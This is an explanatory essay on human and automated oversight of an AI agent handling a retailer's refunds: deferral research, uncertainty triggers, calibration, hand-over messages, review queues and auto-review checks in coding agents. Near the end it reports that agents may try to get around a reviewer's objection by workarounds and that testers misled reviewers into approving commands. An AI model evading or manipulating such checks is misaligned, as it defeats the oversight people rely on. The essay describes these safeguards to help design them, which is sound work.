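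In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat "defer" as an extra answer the program can choose. They prove that their training method leads to the best routing rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Because the program learns to answer and to defer together, it can also concentrate on cases where the human is weak. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, their system got 70% right, compared with 62% for one that estimated the program's and the expert's confidence separately.

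They also used real people's labels for photographs. A typical person was right 95.2% of the time, their system 96.3% and the separate-confidence system 95.1%. They needed human labels for only 5,000 images, because a model used those labels to predict where people would err on another 50,000. Their system was only slightly more accurate than people alone, but people had to label only about half of the images.

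Their test on offensive tweets shows why accuracy isn't enough. The program alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was 3 points. When the separate-confidence method combined the two, the gap grew to 45 points. With a different simulated reviewer, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it shrank to 15. Because a fair reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair system, developers have to measure fairness on the final decisions.

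The retailer probably can't retrain the model behind its agent, but it could train a separate router. Getting the training data is difficult because the router has to learn from cases that both the agent and an employee have handled, including the kinds the agent normally completes by itself. Reviewing 1,000 ordinary requests would cost $6,000 and reveal only about 45 agent errors. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this cost by choosing which expert, if any, to consult about each training case. They matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the consultations. Their experts can include stronger models, so a router could also learn when to send a request to one of them instead of an employee.

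Data on reviewers' accuracy also goes out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's router uses a person's recent results to decide whether to send them the next case, and it outperformed routers that assume constant reliability. However, the human experts were simulated, as in much of this research. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists fixed expert behaviour and a lack of interaction with experts among the field's usual limitations.

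The retailer has little reason to train a router for the split refunds, because it already has a clear condition and a good rule. Learning to defer is more promising for tasks like content moderation, where people have already judged many cases and nobody can easily state which ones they judge better than the model does.

### The objection to accumulating special cases

Someone could accept the calculations for one region and still object to repeating the exercise for many. After a year, the retailer might have 40 regions, each with its own treatment, and any of the 780 pairs of treatments could conflict. For example, the rule for split refunds might release money on an order that another rule is holding for suspected fraud. Every policy change could require edits in several places. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that for an agent with hundreds of tools, specifying what each tool requires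 becomes a governance problem that engineers can't solve alone. A better model might also make much of the work unnecessary.

There is evidence for this objection. Elder and colleagues found that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, and that conflict between them is an important reason. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested small open models with helper agents, each meant to prevent certain errors, for example by extracting the relevant policy rules. With every helper switched on, one model completed 27% of retail tasks, compared with 38% for a simpler agent without helpers. The extra text used up the model's limited context capacity.

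However, the same experiment suggests that the damage comes from applying every helper to every case. Saeidi and colleagues analysed each model's failures and switched on only the helpers that addressed the most common ones. With those helpers, the same model completed 40.5% of the retail tasks. They added about 30% to the text it processed, whereas the full set added 50% or more. The advantage over using every helper was much smaller in some other tests. The researchers also chose the helpers by studying failures on the same benchmarks they used for testing, which may make the method look better than it is.

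Code can avoid much of that damage if its trigger is narrow. The split-refund rule runs only when an order has two payment methods, and it adds nothing to the agent's instructions for the other 9,800 requests. Broad triggers are riskier. If 20 independent checks ran on every action and each wrongly blocked 1.4% of correct ones, together they would block about a quarter of correct actions.

The retailer can also limit how many special cases it creates. A region with five cases a week doesn't justify a $3,000 rule, so an employee can handle those cases, or the retailer can accept the errors. When several regions have the same cause, one general repair may replace several rules, as when Song and colleagues changed the retail tools to return sorted results. The owner of each register entry can remove its treatment when a better model makes that treatment unnecessary.

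The remaining treatments can still conflict. The retailer has to decide which one takes priority, for example by letting a fraud hold override a refund rule. It also has to test orders that trigger both.

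## Recognising at run time that a case needs special treatment

A coded rule or a reviewer can help with a two-payment refund only if a trigger flags it among the week's 10,000 requests before the refund is paid. Some triggers detect requests that fall in a region already listed in the failure register. Others fire when the agent shows signs of uncertainty, whatever the request is about, so they may catch cases in regions nobody has recorded.

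### Triggers for recorded regions

A rule on a field is enough to detect the split refunds. The register's trigger counts the payment methods on the order, and it finds all 200 with no false alarms. Developers can write similar rules for any condition on stored data, such as the value of an order or the age of the data a tool returned.

Other conditions depend on meaning, such as "the customer is asking on behalf of someone else". A developer can detect these by training a classifier on the register's examples and other labelled cases, or by having a language model check each new request against the condition, as in semantic slicing. Either method will miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

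Suppose the retailer couldn't read its payment records and had to recognise two-payment refunds from customers' messages. Its classifier finds 80% of the 200 refunds and wrongly fires on 3% of the other 9,800 requests. It therefore escalates 160 + 294 = 454 cases, and only 35% of them belong to the region. If the region makes up a share *b* of traffic, and the trigger fires on a share *s* of the region and a share *f* of everything else, the share of escalated cases that belong is

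*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The result is poor because ordinary requests outnumber these refunds by 49 to 1. If the region made up 20% of traffic, 87% of the escalated cases would belong to it. In a test set with equal numbers of cases inside and outside the region, 96% would, so a developer who tests only on such a set will greatly overestimate the share in real traffic.

The false alarms also lower the error rate enough that review no longer pays for itself. The 454 cases contain about 61 errors, 48 in the region and 13 among the false alarms. That is an error rate of 13.5%, just below the 15% at which a $6 review breaks even.

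| Trigger | Cases escalated | Share that belong | Cost of reviews | Saving if reviewers are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the payment record | 200 | 100% | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Classifier, 3% false alarms | 454 | 35% | $2,724 | $2,448 |
| Classifier, 1% false alarms | 258 | 62% | $1,548 | $2,096 |
| Classifier, 3% false alarms, run only on refunds | 184 | 87% | $1,104 | $1,963 |

The classifier saves money only if it fires on fewer than about 2.3% of ordinary requests. A small test can't show whether it does. Nine false alarms in 300 ordinary requests is a rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the true rate could still be below 2.3%.

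The last row of the table shows an easier remedy. Software can detect exactly when the agent is about to make a refund, so the classifier only has to examine those 1,000 requests a week. Its false alarm rate would probably be higher on these requests, since a one-card refund looks more like a two-payment refund than a question about opening hours does. Even at 10%, it would raise only 80 false alarms a week.

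### Signals of uncertainty

A trigger for unrecorded regions has to rely on some sign that the agent may be wrong. Developers have four main options.

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. Software can average the negative logarithms of those probabilities over an answer of *L* tokens, −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*ᵢ, and treat a high value as a warning. Perplexity, a common measure, is based on this average. The calculation takes very little computation, but it requires access to the probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested only open-weight models because closed ones did not provide them. The average can also be high when only the wording is uncertain. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which give the same answer.

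**Disagreement between repeated answers.** Software asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree in meaning. This would catch the case of the customer who bought two jackets if the agent picks a different jacket each time. But taking five samples at each of 20 steps means 100 model calls instead of 20. Lin and colleagues add that repeating a whole run may be impossible, because a run that sends an email would send it again.

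**Stated confidence.** The agent gives its chance of success as a number. This adds one line of output per step and works with any model, but the numbers may barely vary. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), one agent stated complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

**Conformal prediction** uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep open. Suppose the model gave the correct action a probability of at least 0.25 in 90% of past cases. For a new case, software keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25 and escalates if more than one remains. The remaining actions will include the correct one about 90% of the time, provided new cases resemble the old ones. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. The 90%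 guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the rate may be much lower in a small region. And an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, which breaks the statistical assumption behind the guarantee.

Researchers often measure such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.7 might flag 30% of errors along with 10% of correct cases. On the retailer's 9,800 other requests, it would escalate 132 errors and 936 correct cases. Only 12% of the escalated cases would be errors, so reviewing them would lose money. A stricter threshold could make review worthwhile, but it would catch far fewer errors.

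AUROC measures only ranking. Applying the retailer's 85% break-even rate also requires a calibrated score, meaning that the agent is right in about 85% of the cases where it states 85% confidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats raw signals as evidence that a developer must convert into a probability using past runs with known outcomes. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that errors in this conversion limit how much an escalation rule can save.

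Calibration isn't enough either. An agent that stated 95% confidence for every request would be perfectly calibrated across the retailer's traffic, but its scores wouldn't help identify which cases need special treatment. It would also be 25 points too confident on the split refunds, and a correction fitted to all requests would not reveal that.

### Deferring uncertain actions to a larger model

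Piatrashyn and colleagues built ReDAct, which uses uncertainty to decide when to switch models during a run. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and then chooses an action in a separate call. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

To decide where to measure uncertainty, the researchers collected 2,411 steps from 100 runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Another model judged 1,555 of the steps correct and 856 incorrect. The average uncertainty over possible next tokens separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 when measured on the action, but only 0.60 on the reasoning. Two other measures based on token probabilities also did better on the action, one of them only slightly. For the retailer, this suggests measuring uncertainty on the refund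 call itself, not on the reasoning before it.

Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the larger model would act about five times per run, then tested the system on 400 tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one, with perplexity as the signal:

| | Success rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Deferring at random | 76.0% | $13.84 |
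| Deferring when uncertain | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Large model alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

The system almost matched the large model while using it for only about 15% of steps. But random deferral achieved most of the gain, so the uncertainty signal added only three points. With GPT-5.2 as the large model, uncertainty-based deferral reached 80.8% and random deferral 77.0%. On MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles, deferring to GPT-5.2 raised the small model's success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

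In ALFWorld, most deferrals came late because the small model became less certain as it continued on a wrong course of action. Late deferral is acceptable when the larger model can still recover, but not when the agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending a refund.

Li, Duan and colleagues tested whether uncertainty indicates when help will work. In 1,864 runs, they tried each of four kinds of help at every step except the last and let the agent finish each time, producing about 82,000 continuations. Combined uncertainty signals identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no signal reliably identified the step where help would do the most good. For one kind of help, the best signal's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of helping at each step.

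When ReDAct's trigger acted during runs on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, one agent's success rate rose from 69.0% to 69.4% and another's fell from 65.5% to 64.3%. The trigger worked much better on ALFWorld, where it raised the second agent's rate from 52.5% to 69.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a trigger's gains will carry over to a different task.

Interventions can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Intervening at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Duan and colleagues got better results by training a monitor on the measured effects of interventions and limiting how often it disturbed successful runs. The monitor improved on the unaided agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average, but collecting its training data required rerunning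 the agent from every step.

### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the run

A trigger that checks each step separately can miss risk that builds up over the run. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. That is below the retailer's 85% break-even rate, even though no single step looks doubtful.

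Errors are rarely independent, however. With the same step figures, 99% of runs would be free of errors if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, but only 80% would be if no run contained more than one error. The success rate of the run therefore can't be calculated from the step figures alone.

Lin and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent got all 20 right in 62% of runs. Errors tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

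Multiplying the confidence figures also magnifies their errors. If an agent states 99% confidence at each of 20 steps but is right only 97% of the time, the product is 82%, but the true chance of an error-free run is 54%, assuming the steps are independent. In another test by Lin and colleagues, models answered questions in chains of four, and calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points on single questions grew to 36 to 53 points for whole chains.

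The alternative is to ask the agent, at each step, how likely the whole run is to succeed, and to check its answers against the outcomes of past runs.

### Comparing stated confidence with the step number

Lin and colleagues compared such forecasts with a baseline that predicts success from the current step number alone. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so a high step number suggests that the run will fail. For the Qwen agent, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the agent's stated confidence. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. An AUROC below 0.5 means that this agent tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

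The result was different for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. Most runs took about three steps, so the step number did little to distinguish them. An older Qwen model's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the baseline (0.59 versus 0.56), but the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ranked them clearly better, although it greatly overstated the chance of success. Stated confidence didn't consistently beat the step number, and the retailer would have to test both on its own runs to find out which works better.

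All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent's forecasts over the last ten steps averaged 42 percentage points above its actual success rate, and the Llama agent's averaged 83 points above. A fixed threshold on stated confidence would therefore let too many runs continue when they were most likely to fail. Averaging over all steps can hide this problem if an agent starts out underconfident, as the Qwen agent did.

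Li, Yu and colleagues found a more encouraging result, but only at the end of runs. They gave five open-weight models difficult research questions that could take up to 80 searches and page visits. The confidence that the models stated with their final answers had an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. They attribute this to agents changing direction, because low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor guide to the answer it will eventually find. They recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again.

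Confidence reported at the end of a task worked much less well for programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models each assessed proposed fixes to 100 software problems. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes an average 73% chance of being right, but only 35% were. The AUROC for the three models ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. One possible reason is that a research agent can check an answer against the clues in the question, whereas wrong code can look entirely plausible.

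Asking the three models to search for bugs before estimating a fix's chance of working helped somewhat. The share of failed fixes they rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But the request lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad fixes about equally, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better for that model. Kaddour and colleagues used models that are no longer the strongest, and current ones may judge their own work better.

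Developers can also train an agent to predict its outcomes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for stating confidence that matched the final result of a run. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. A formula using only the step number and output length did better in two of the three. The trained confidence was still somewhat predictive after Hathidara controlled for those two factors.

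The agent learned best to predict which tasks it would fail, and it could do so from the first step. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore similar to a failure register, since both identify difficult kinds of task, but a person can read and correct a register entry.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

Many agents have no separate trigger. Their instructions tell them to ask for help when unsure, and the model decides when it is unsure enough to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this decision. The models predicted human choices and outcomes, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, a guest would cancel a hotel booking or readers would call a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

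In the main tests, the prompt included a sentence about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the prompt stated that the rule was perfectly accurate.

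Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of a larger model in the same family. If the retailer switched models but kept the same instructions, the number of escalations could change severalfold. A model with a threshold of 53% would usually act on the split refunds, where the agent is right 70% of the time, while a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate those and most of the ordinary requests.

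The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Averages can hide opposite errors in an agent's confidence, just as they can hide a failure region. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some comments.

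Overconfidence was also largely unrelated to how often a model acted instead of escalating. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most cases. Correcting a model's confidence therefore won't necessarily correct its decisions.

Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the break-even accuracy. They counted how often each model chose the cheaper option:

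| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Cost information barely helped Qwen unless the model could also reason about it. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better. Even with both cost information and reasoning, the models chose the more expensive option in 13% to 21% of cases.

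Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. The model learned to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result was greater than one. It then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training.

Without the sentence about accuracy, the model's score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. The 84% includes cases where errors were so expensive that almost any figure would lead to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the score was only 48% to 68%.

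### Giving the agent figures from the register

The trained model could do the calculation but lacked a figure for how often it was right, which the failure register provides. When the agent is about to make a two-payment refund, software could add a note that it gets 70% of such refunds right, that an error costs $40 and that a review costs $6. The agent would calculate an expected error cost of $12, which is more than the cost of a review, and escalate. This goes beyond the experiment, where the figures described the accuracy of a statistical rule rather than the agent's.

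For these refunds, however, the agent doesn't need to do the calculation. Software that can recognise the region and look up its error rate can also compare $12 with $6, and will always do so correctly. Supplying the figures makes more sense when the agent has to judge something that software can't, such as whether the customer is asking on behalf of someone else. The retailer should supply only the entry that might apply, since models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them.

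The agent also depends on current figures. If a new release gets 95% of split refunds right but the register still lists 70%, the agent will keep escalating them. For a region nobody has recorded, the software can supply only the overall success rate. If that rate is 95%, the expected error cost is $2, so the agent will act even if its true success rate in that region is 50%.

Recording failures may also help models that haven't had special training. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), every model tested was overconfident. When the conversation included their own earlier failures, some models became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others didn't. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, which again suggests that the estimates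 were the main problem. The retailer would have to test whether a record of failures helps its own model.

### Confident errors

Uncertainty triggers miss any error that an agent makes without showing doubt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied one such case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They asked models trivia and science questions and drew 15 extra answers to each. A measure of disagreement among the answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse, when all the answers agreed.

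Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are well behind current models. If the pattern still holds, checking for disagreement will detect a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they know the right one, and they can do so confidently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10% to 40% of these errors were above the best threshold for separating certain answers from uncertain ones. Agents make confident errors too. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the two agents tested by Lin and colleagues stated about 85% confidence in their first mistaken action. At most 10% of those runs succeeded.

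A different model can catch some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Combining signals from the original model and a second one improved detection of consistent errors in all of Tan and colleagues' tests. The retailer could have a model from another company check proposed refunds. But if the refund tool's documentation is wrong, both models may make the same mistake.

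Suppose the retailer's agent misunderstands the refund rules in 50 of its 60 wrong split refunds and processes each of those 50 with full confidence. An uncertainty trigger could catch at most the other ten, unless the retailer set it to escalate nearly everything. The rule that counts payment methods catches all 60 because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The retailer has no such rule for the 440 errors outside split refunds, so any that the agent makes confidently will go through until someone compares its work with the correct result.

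## Handing a case to a person

When the trigger holds a two-payment refund, the agent has already read the customer's message, opened the payment record and decided how much to send to each payment method. An employee now has to make one decision, and the software may then have to finish the task. If the hand-over is poor, the employee may approve a refund without understanding it, or the software may send the money twice.

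### Stopping at the refund tool

The best time to pause an agent is right before an irreversible action, when it has already collected the facts the reviewer needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent that can cancel orders, with a cancellation tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. When the agent calls the tool, the software saves the state of the run and records a request for approval instead of running the tool. The same run continues after the reviewer approves or rejects the cancellation.

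OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tool that carries out the action. In its software, a check on incoming requests runs only for the first agent in a chain. If the retailer's main agent passed refunds to a specialised one, a check on the customer's opening message would not cover the proposed amounts.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets developers add a condition so that only some calls to a tool pause for review. The retailer could use this to hold only two-payment refunds. But the software tests the condition again when the run resumes, and if the condition is no longer met, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if a fault made the payment system return only one of the two payment methods at that moment, a refund the employee had rejected would still go out. The retailer can prevent this by saving the first result with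 the paused run and reusing it when the run resumes.

### Saving the run

An employee may answer in two minutes or after a weekend. A program that keeps the case only in memory while it waits will lose it if the program restarts. Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?*, a guide from a company that sells software for this purpose, points out that a three-day wait usually spans several software updates, each of which ends the waiting process. The retailer should therefore store the paused run in a database, including the step it reached, the proposed refund, the evidence, the people allowed to decide and the deadline.

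Resuming a run can repeat things the agent has already done. LangChain's software restarts from the beginning of the step that contained the pause, not from the line where it stopped. If that step emails the customer to confirm a refund and then pauses, the customer will get the email twice. Developers can put the email after the pause or in a separate step. They can also make repetition harmless, for instance by giving each refund a unique number that the payment system will accept only once.

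The facts may have changed while the case waited for a person, so LangChain advises rechecking prices, stock and policies before acting. For a refund, the software should also check whether the customer has already been paid, since they may have phoned and got the money from another employee.

### A bad message and a good one

The employee will see the case for the first time in the hand-over message. This one makes the review harder than it needs to be:

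> Refund needs human review. Confidence: 62%. The customer first wrote on Monday about a jacket and has contacted us twice since. Full trace attached (38 steps). Approve?

The employee can't tell how much money would go where, why the software stopped the refund or what to check. They can read all 38 steps, or they can trust the agent and click "approve". A better message would be:

> Please decide by 3 p.m. how to refund order 48213. No money has moved yet. The customer returned a $120 jacket, which she bought with $80 from a gift card and $40 from a credit card. The agent proposes to send all $120 to the credit card. You are getting this case because the order has two payment methods, and the agent gets about 30% of these refunds wrong, often by sending the whole sum to the credit card. Please compare the proposal with the payment record (link). You can approve the refund, change the amounts,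 reject it with a reason, or take over the conversation. If you don't answer by 3 p.m., the case will go to the payments team leader and the refund will stay on hold. The customer knows that an employee is checking it.

The employee can now see within seconds that $80 should go back to the gift card. The reason for the hand-over and the description of the usual mistake come directly from the failure register.

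Software should also copy the amounts from the payment record and the refund call, not from the agent's account of the case, because an agent that has misunderstood the payment may give a convincing but wrong description of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar safeguard in Claude Code, its programming agent. An automatic check reviews risky actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision. The agent's reasoning can go behind a link, since an employee may still need it for some cases.

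### If nobody answers

LangChain's software waits indefinitely for a person to respond by default, so a customer whose refund everyone overlooks would never get the money. Akka recommends setting a deadline when the run pauses, after which the case goes to a wider group or expires with a recorded outcome.

The developer also has to decide what happens to an action if no reviewer answers in time. In its advice on agents for cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out. That is a sensible default for refunds too, because the retailer can still pay a late refund but may not be able to recover a wrong one. Refusing is riskier if the action would stop a parcel from going to the wrong address, since the parcel may leave before a reviewer answers. For each action, the developer has to compare the harm from acting without approval with the harm from waiting.

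An agent may also mistake silence for a refusal and tell the customer that the company has declined the refund. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how its programming agent, Codex, avoids this mistake. When an automatic reviewer doesn't answer in time, the software reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

### Returning the decision or keeping the case

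LangChain's software allows four answers to a paused tool call:

| Answer | Does the tool run? | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes, as proposed | The tool's result |
| Edit | Yes, with the reviewer's changes | The tool's result |
| Reject | No | The reviewer's reason |
| Respond | No | The reviewer's message, as if it were the tool's result |

"Respond" is for answering a question the agent has asked a person, such as whether a parcel has reached the warehouse. If an employee used it to refuse a refund, the agent would treat the message as a successful result and might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

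LangChain warns that a large edit to a tool call may make the model reconsider its approach and run the tool again. If an employee changes $120 on the credit card to $80 and $40, the agent might see that the card received less than intended and try to send the rest. One of the software's modes therefore adds a note explaining that a reviewer replaced the original call.

An approval should normally cover only the refund the employee saw. Anthropic's software for developers also lets an application offer "approve and remember", which adds a rule that lets matching calls skip approval in future. This is convenient for harmless, repetitive commands, but on two-payment refunds a single click could turn off review for the whole failure region.

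Sometimes the employee should keep the case, for example when the customer is angry or the agent has misunderstood more than the amounts. The software then has to stop the agent from writing to the customer and send the customer's new messages to the employee. Otherwise the customer may get two different answers.

### How many reviewers the retailer needs

If each review takes five minutes, the 200 two-payment refunds take one employee just under 17 hours a week. The classifier that guessed the payment methods from customers' messages escalated 454 cases, mostly false alarms, and reviewing them all takes about 38 hours. One reviewer working 40 hours can apparently handle them, but the customers will wait a long time.

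Cases don't arrive at neat intervals. When several come in together, a queue forms, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to clear it. If *t* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review begins is

*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Reviewing 454 cases takes 2,270 of the 2,400 available minutes, so *u* is 0.946 and the average wait is about 87 minutes. If two reviewers share one queue, *u* is 0.473 for each, and the average wait is *t* × *u*² / (1 − *u*²), or about 1.4 minutes.

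| Cases a week | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 42% | 4 minutes |
| 430 | 1 | 90% | 43 minutes |
| 454 | 1 | 95% | 87 minutes |
| 470 | 1 | 98% | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 454 | 2 | 47% | 1.4 minutes |

When a reviewer is near full capacity, small changes in the number of cases greatly change the wait. Removing 24 of the 454 cases halves it, while adding 16 nearly triples it. At 480 cases a week, the reviewer has no spare time, and the queue tends to keep growing.

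These formulas assume that:

- cases arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate, and only during the 40 working hours
- reviews average five minutes but vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution)
- reviewers take cases in order of arrival and never stop for a break or other work
- unfinished cases carry over to the next day.

The results are also long-run averages, so the wait in any one week can be much shorter or longer. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait with one reviewer would be half as long, about 44 minutes. But real arrivals are often less even than the formulas assume. A sale can produce a burst of returns, and a refund request sent on Friday evening may wait until Monday no matter how many reviewers work on weekdays.

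The queue also affects the deadline. With one reviewer and 454 cases a week, about 13% of cases would wait more than three hours, so a three-hour deadline would send roughly 60 a week to the team leader. With two reviewers, almost none would wait that long.

The two reviewers would each be free for more than half the week, so they could answer ordinary customer messages between reviews. They should share one queue, because the average wait would rise from 1.4 to 4.5 minutes if each handled a separate half of the cases. If a more accurate trigger is available, such as the rule that counts payment methods, the retailer doesn't need a second reviewer.

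### Checks that answer the agent first

When an automatic check rejects an action, it can give the reason to the agent and let it try again, as the checker in *PolicyGuard* does, instead of sending the case to a person. If the retailer's agent is about to send a replacement coat without looking up whether the customer has returned the first one, it can look up the return. The case goes to an employee only if the agent finds no acceptable way to continue.

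Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes such a check in Cursor, a tool for programmers. A small model reviews risky actions before they run and can open files to see what a command would do. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation to the agent, which can often choose a safer action. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some business customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked.

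The 4% and the 7% measure different things, because a chat can contain many reviewed actions. If each chat had ten reviewed actions, and each action had an independent 4% chance of being blocked, about a third of chats would contain a block. Gomes and McPeak say the agent usually manages to continue after a block, but they don't report the average number of reviewed actions per chat, so readers can't calculate from the two percentages what share of blocks the agent resolved by itself.

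OpenAI's similar system for Codex shows the sequence more clearly. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking permission, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system's use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewing agent, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720. The proportions depend on how much the sandbox allows, so another company could get very different figures.

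The main advantage of sending objections to the agent first is that false alarms do less harm. A false alarm then usually requires only another attempt, whereas sending every objection to an employee costs the retailer a $6 review for each false alarm and adds to the queue. Anthropic's check in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, which would be a serious problem if each wrong block ended a long task.

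But an agent that knows the objection may try to get around it. OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and to either find a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for attempts to manipulate the reviewer, and acknowledge that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands it should have stopped.

Both companies limit the number of blocked attempts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It also reports that the check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. If no user is available, Claude Code ends the process. Codex stops after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

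The two limits detect different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one obstacle. An agent that alternates between blocked and permitted actions would never reach that limit, but it would eventually reach the limit of twenty blocks in total. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 actions on average, so most sessions that reach twenty blocks probably have a real problem.

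The retailer shouldn't use this design for cases that need a person from the start. A second attempt by the agent can't replace a legally required review or settle how much to pay the customer with the damaged wedding dress.

### When an agent stops by itself

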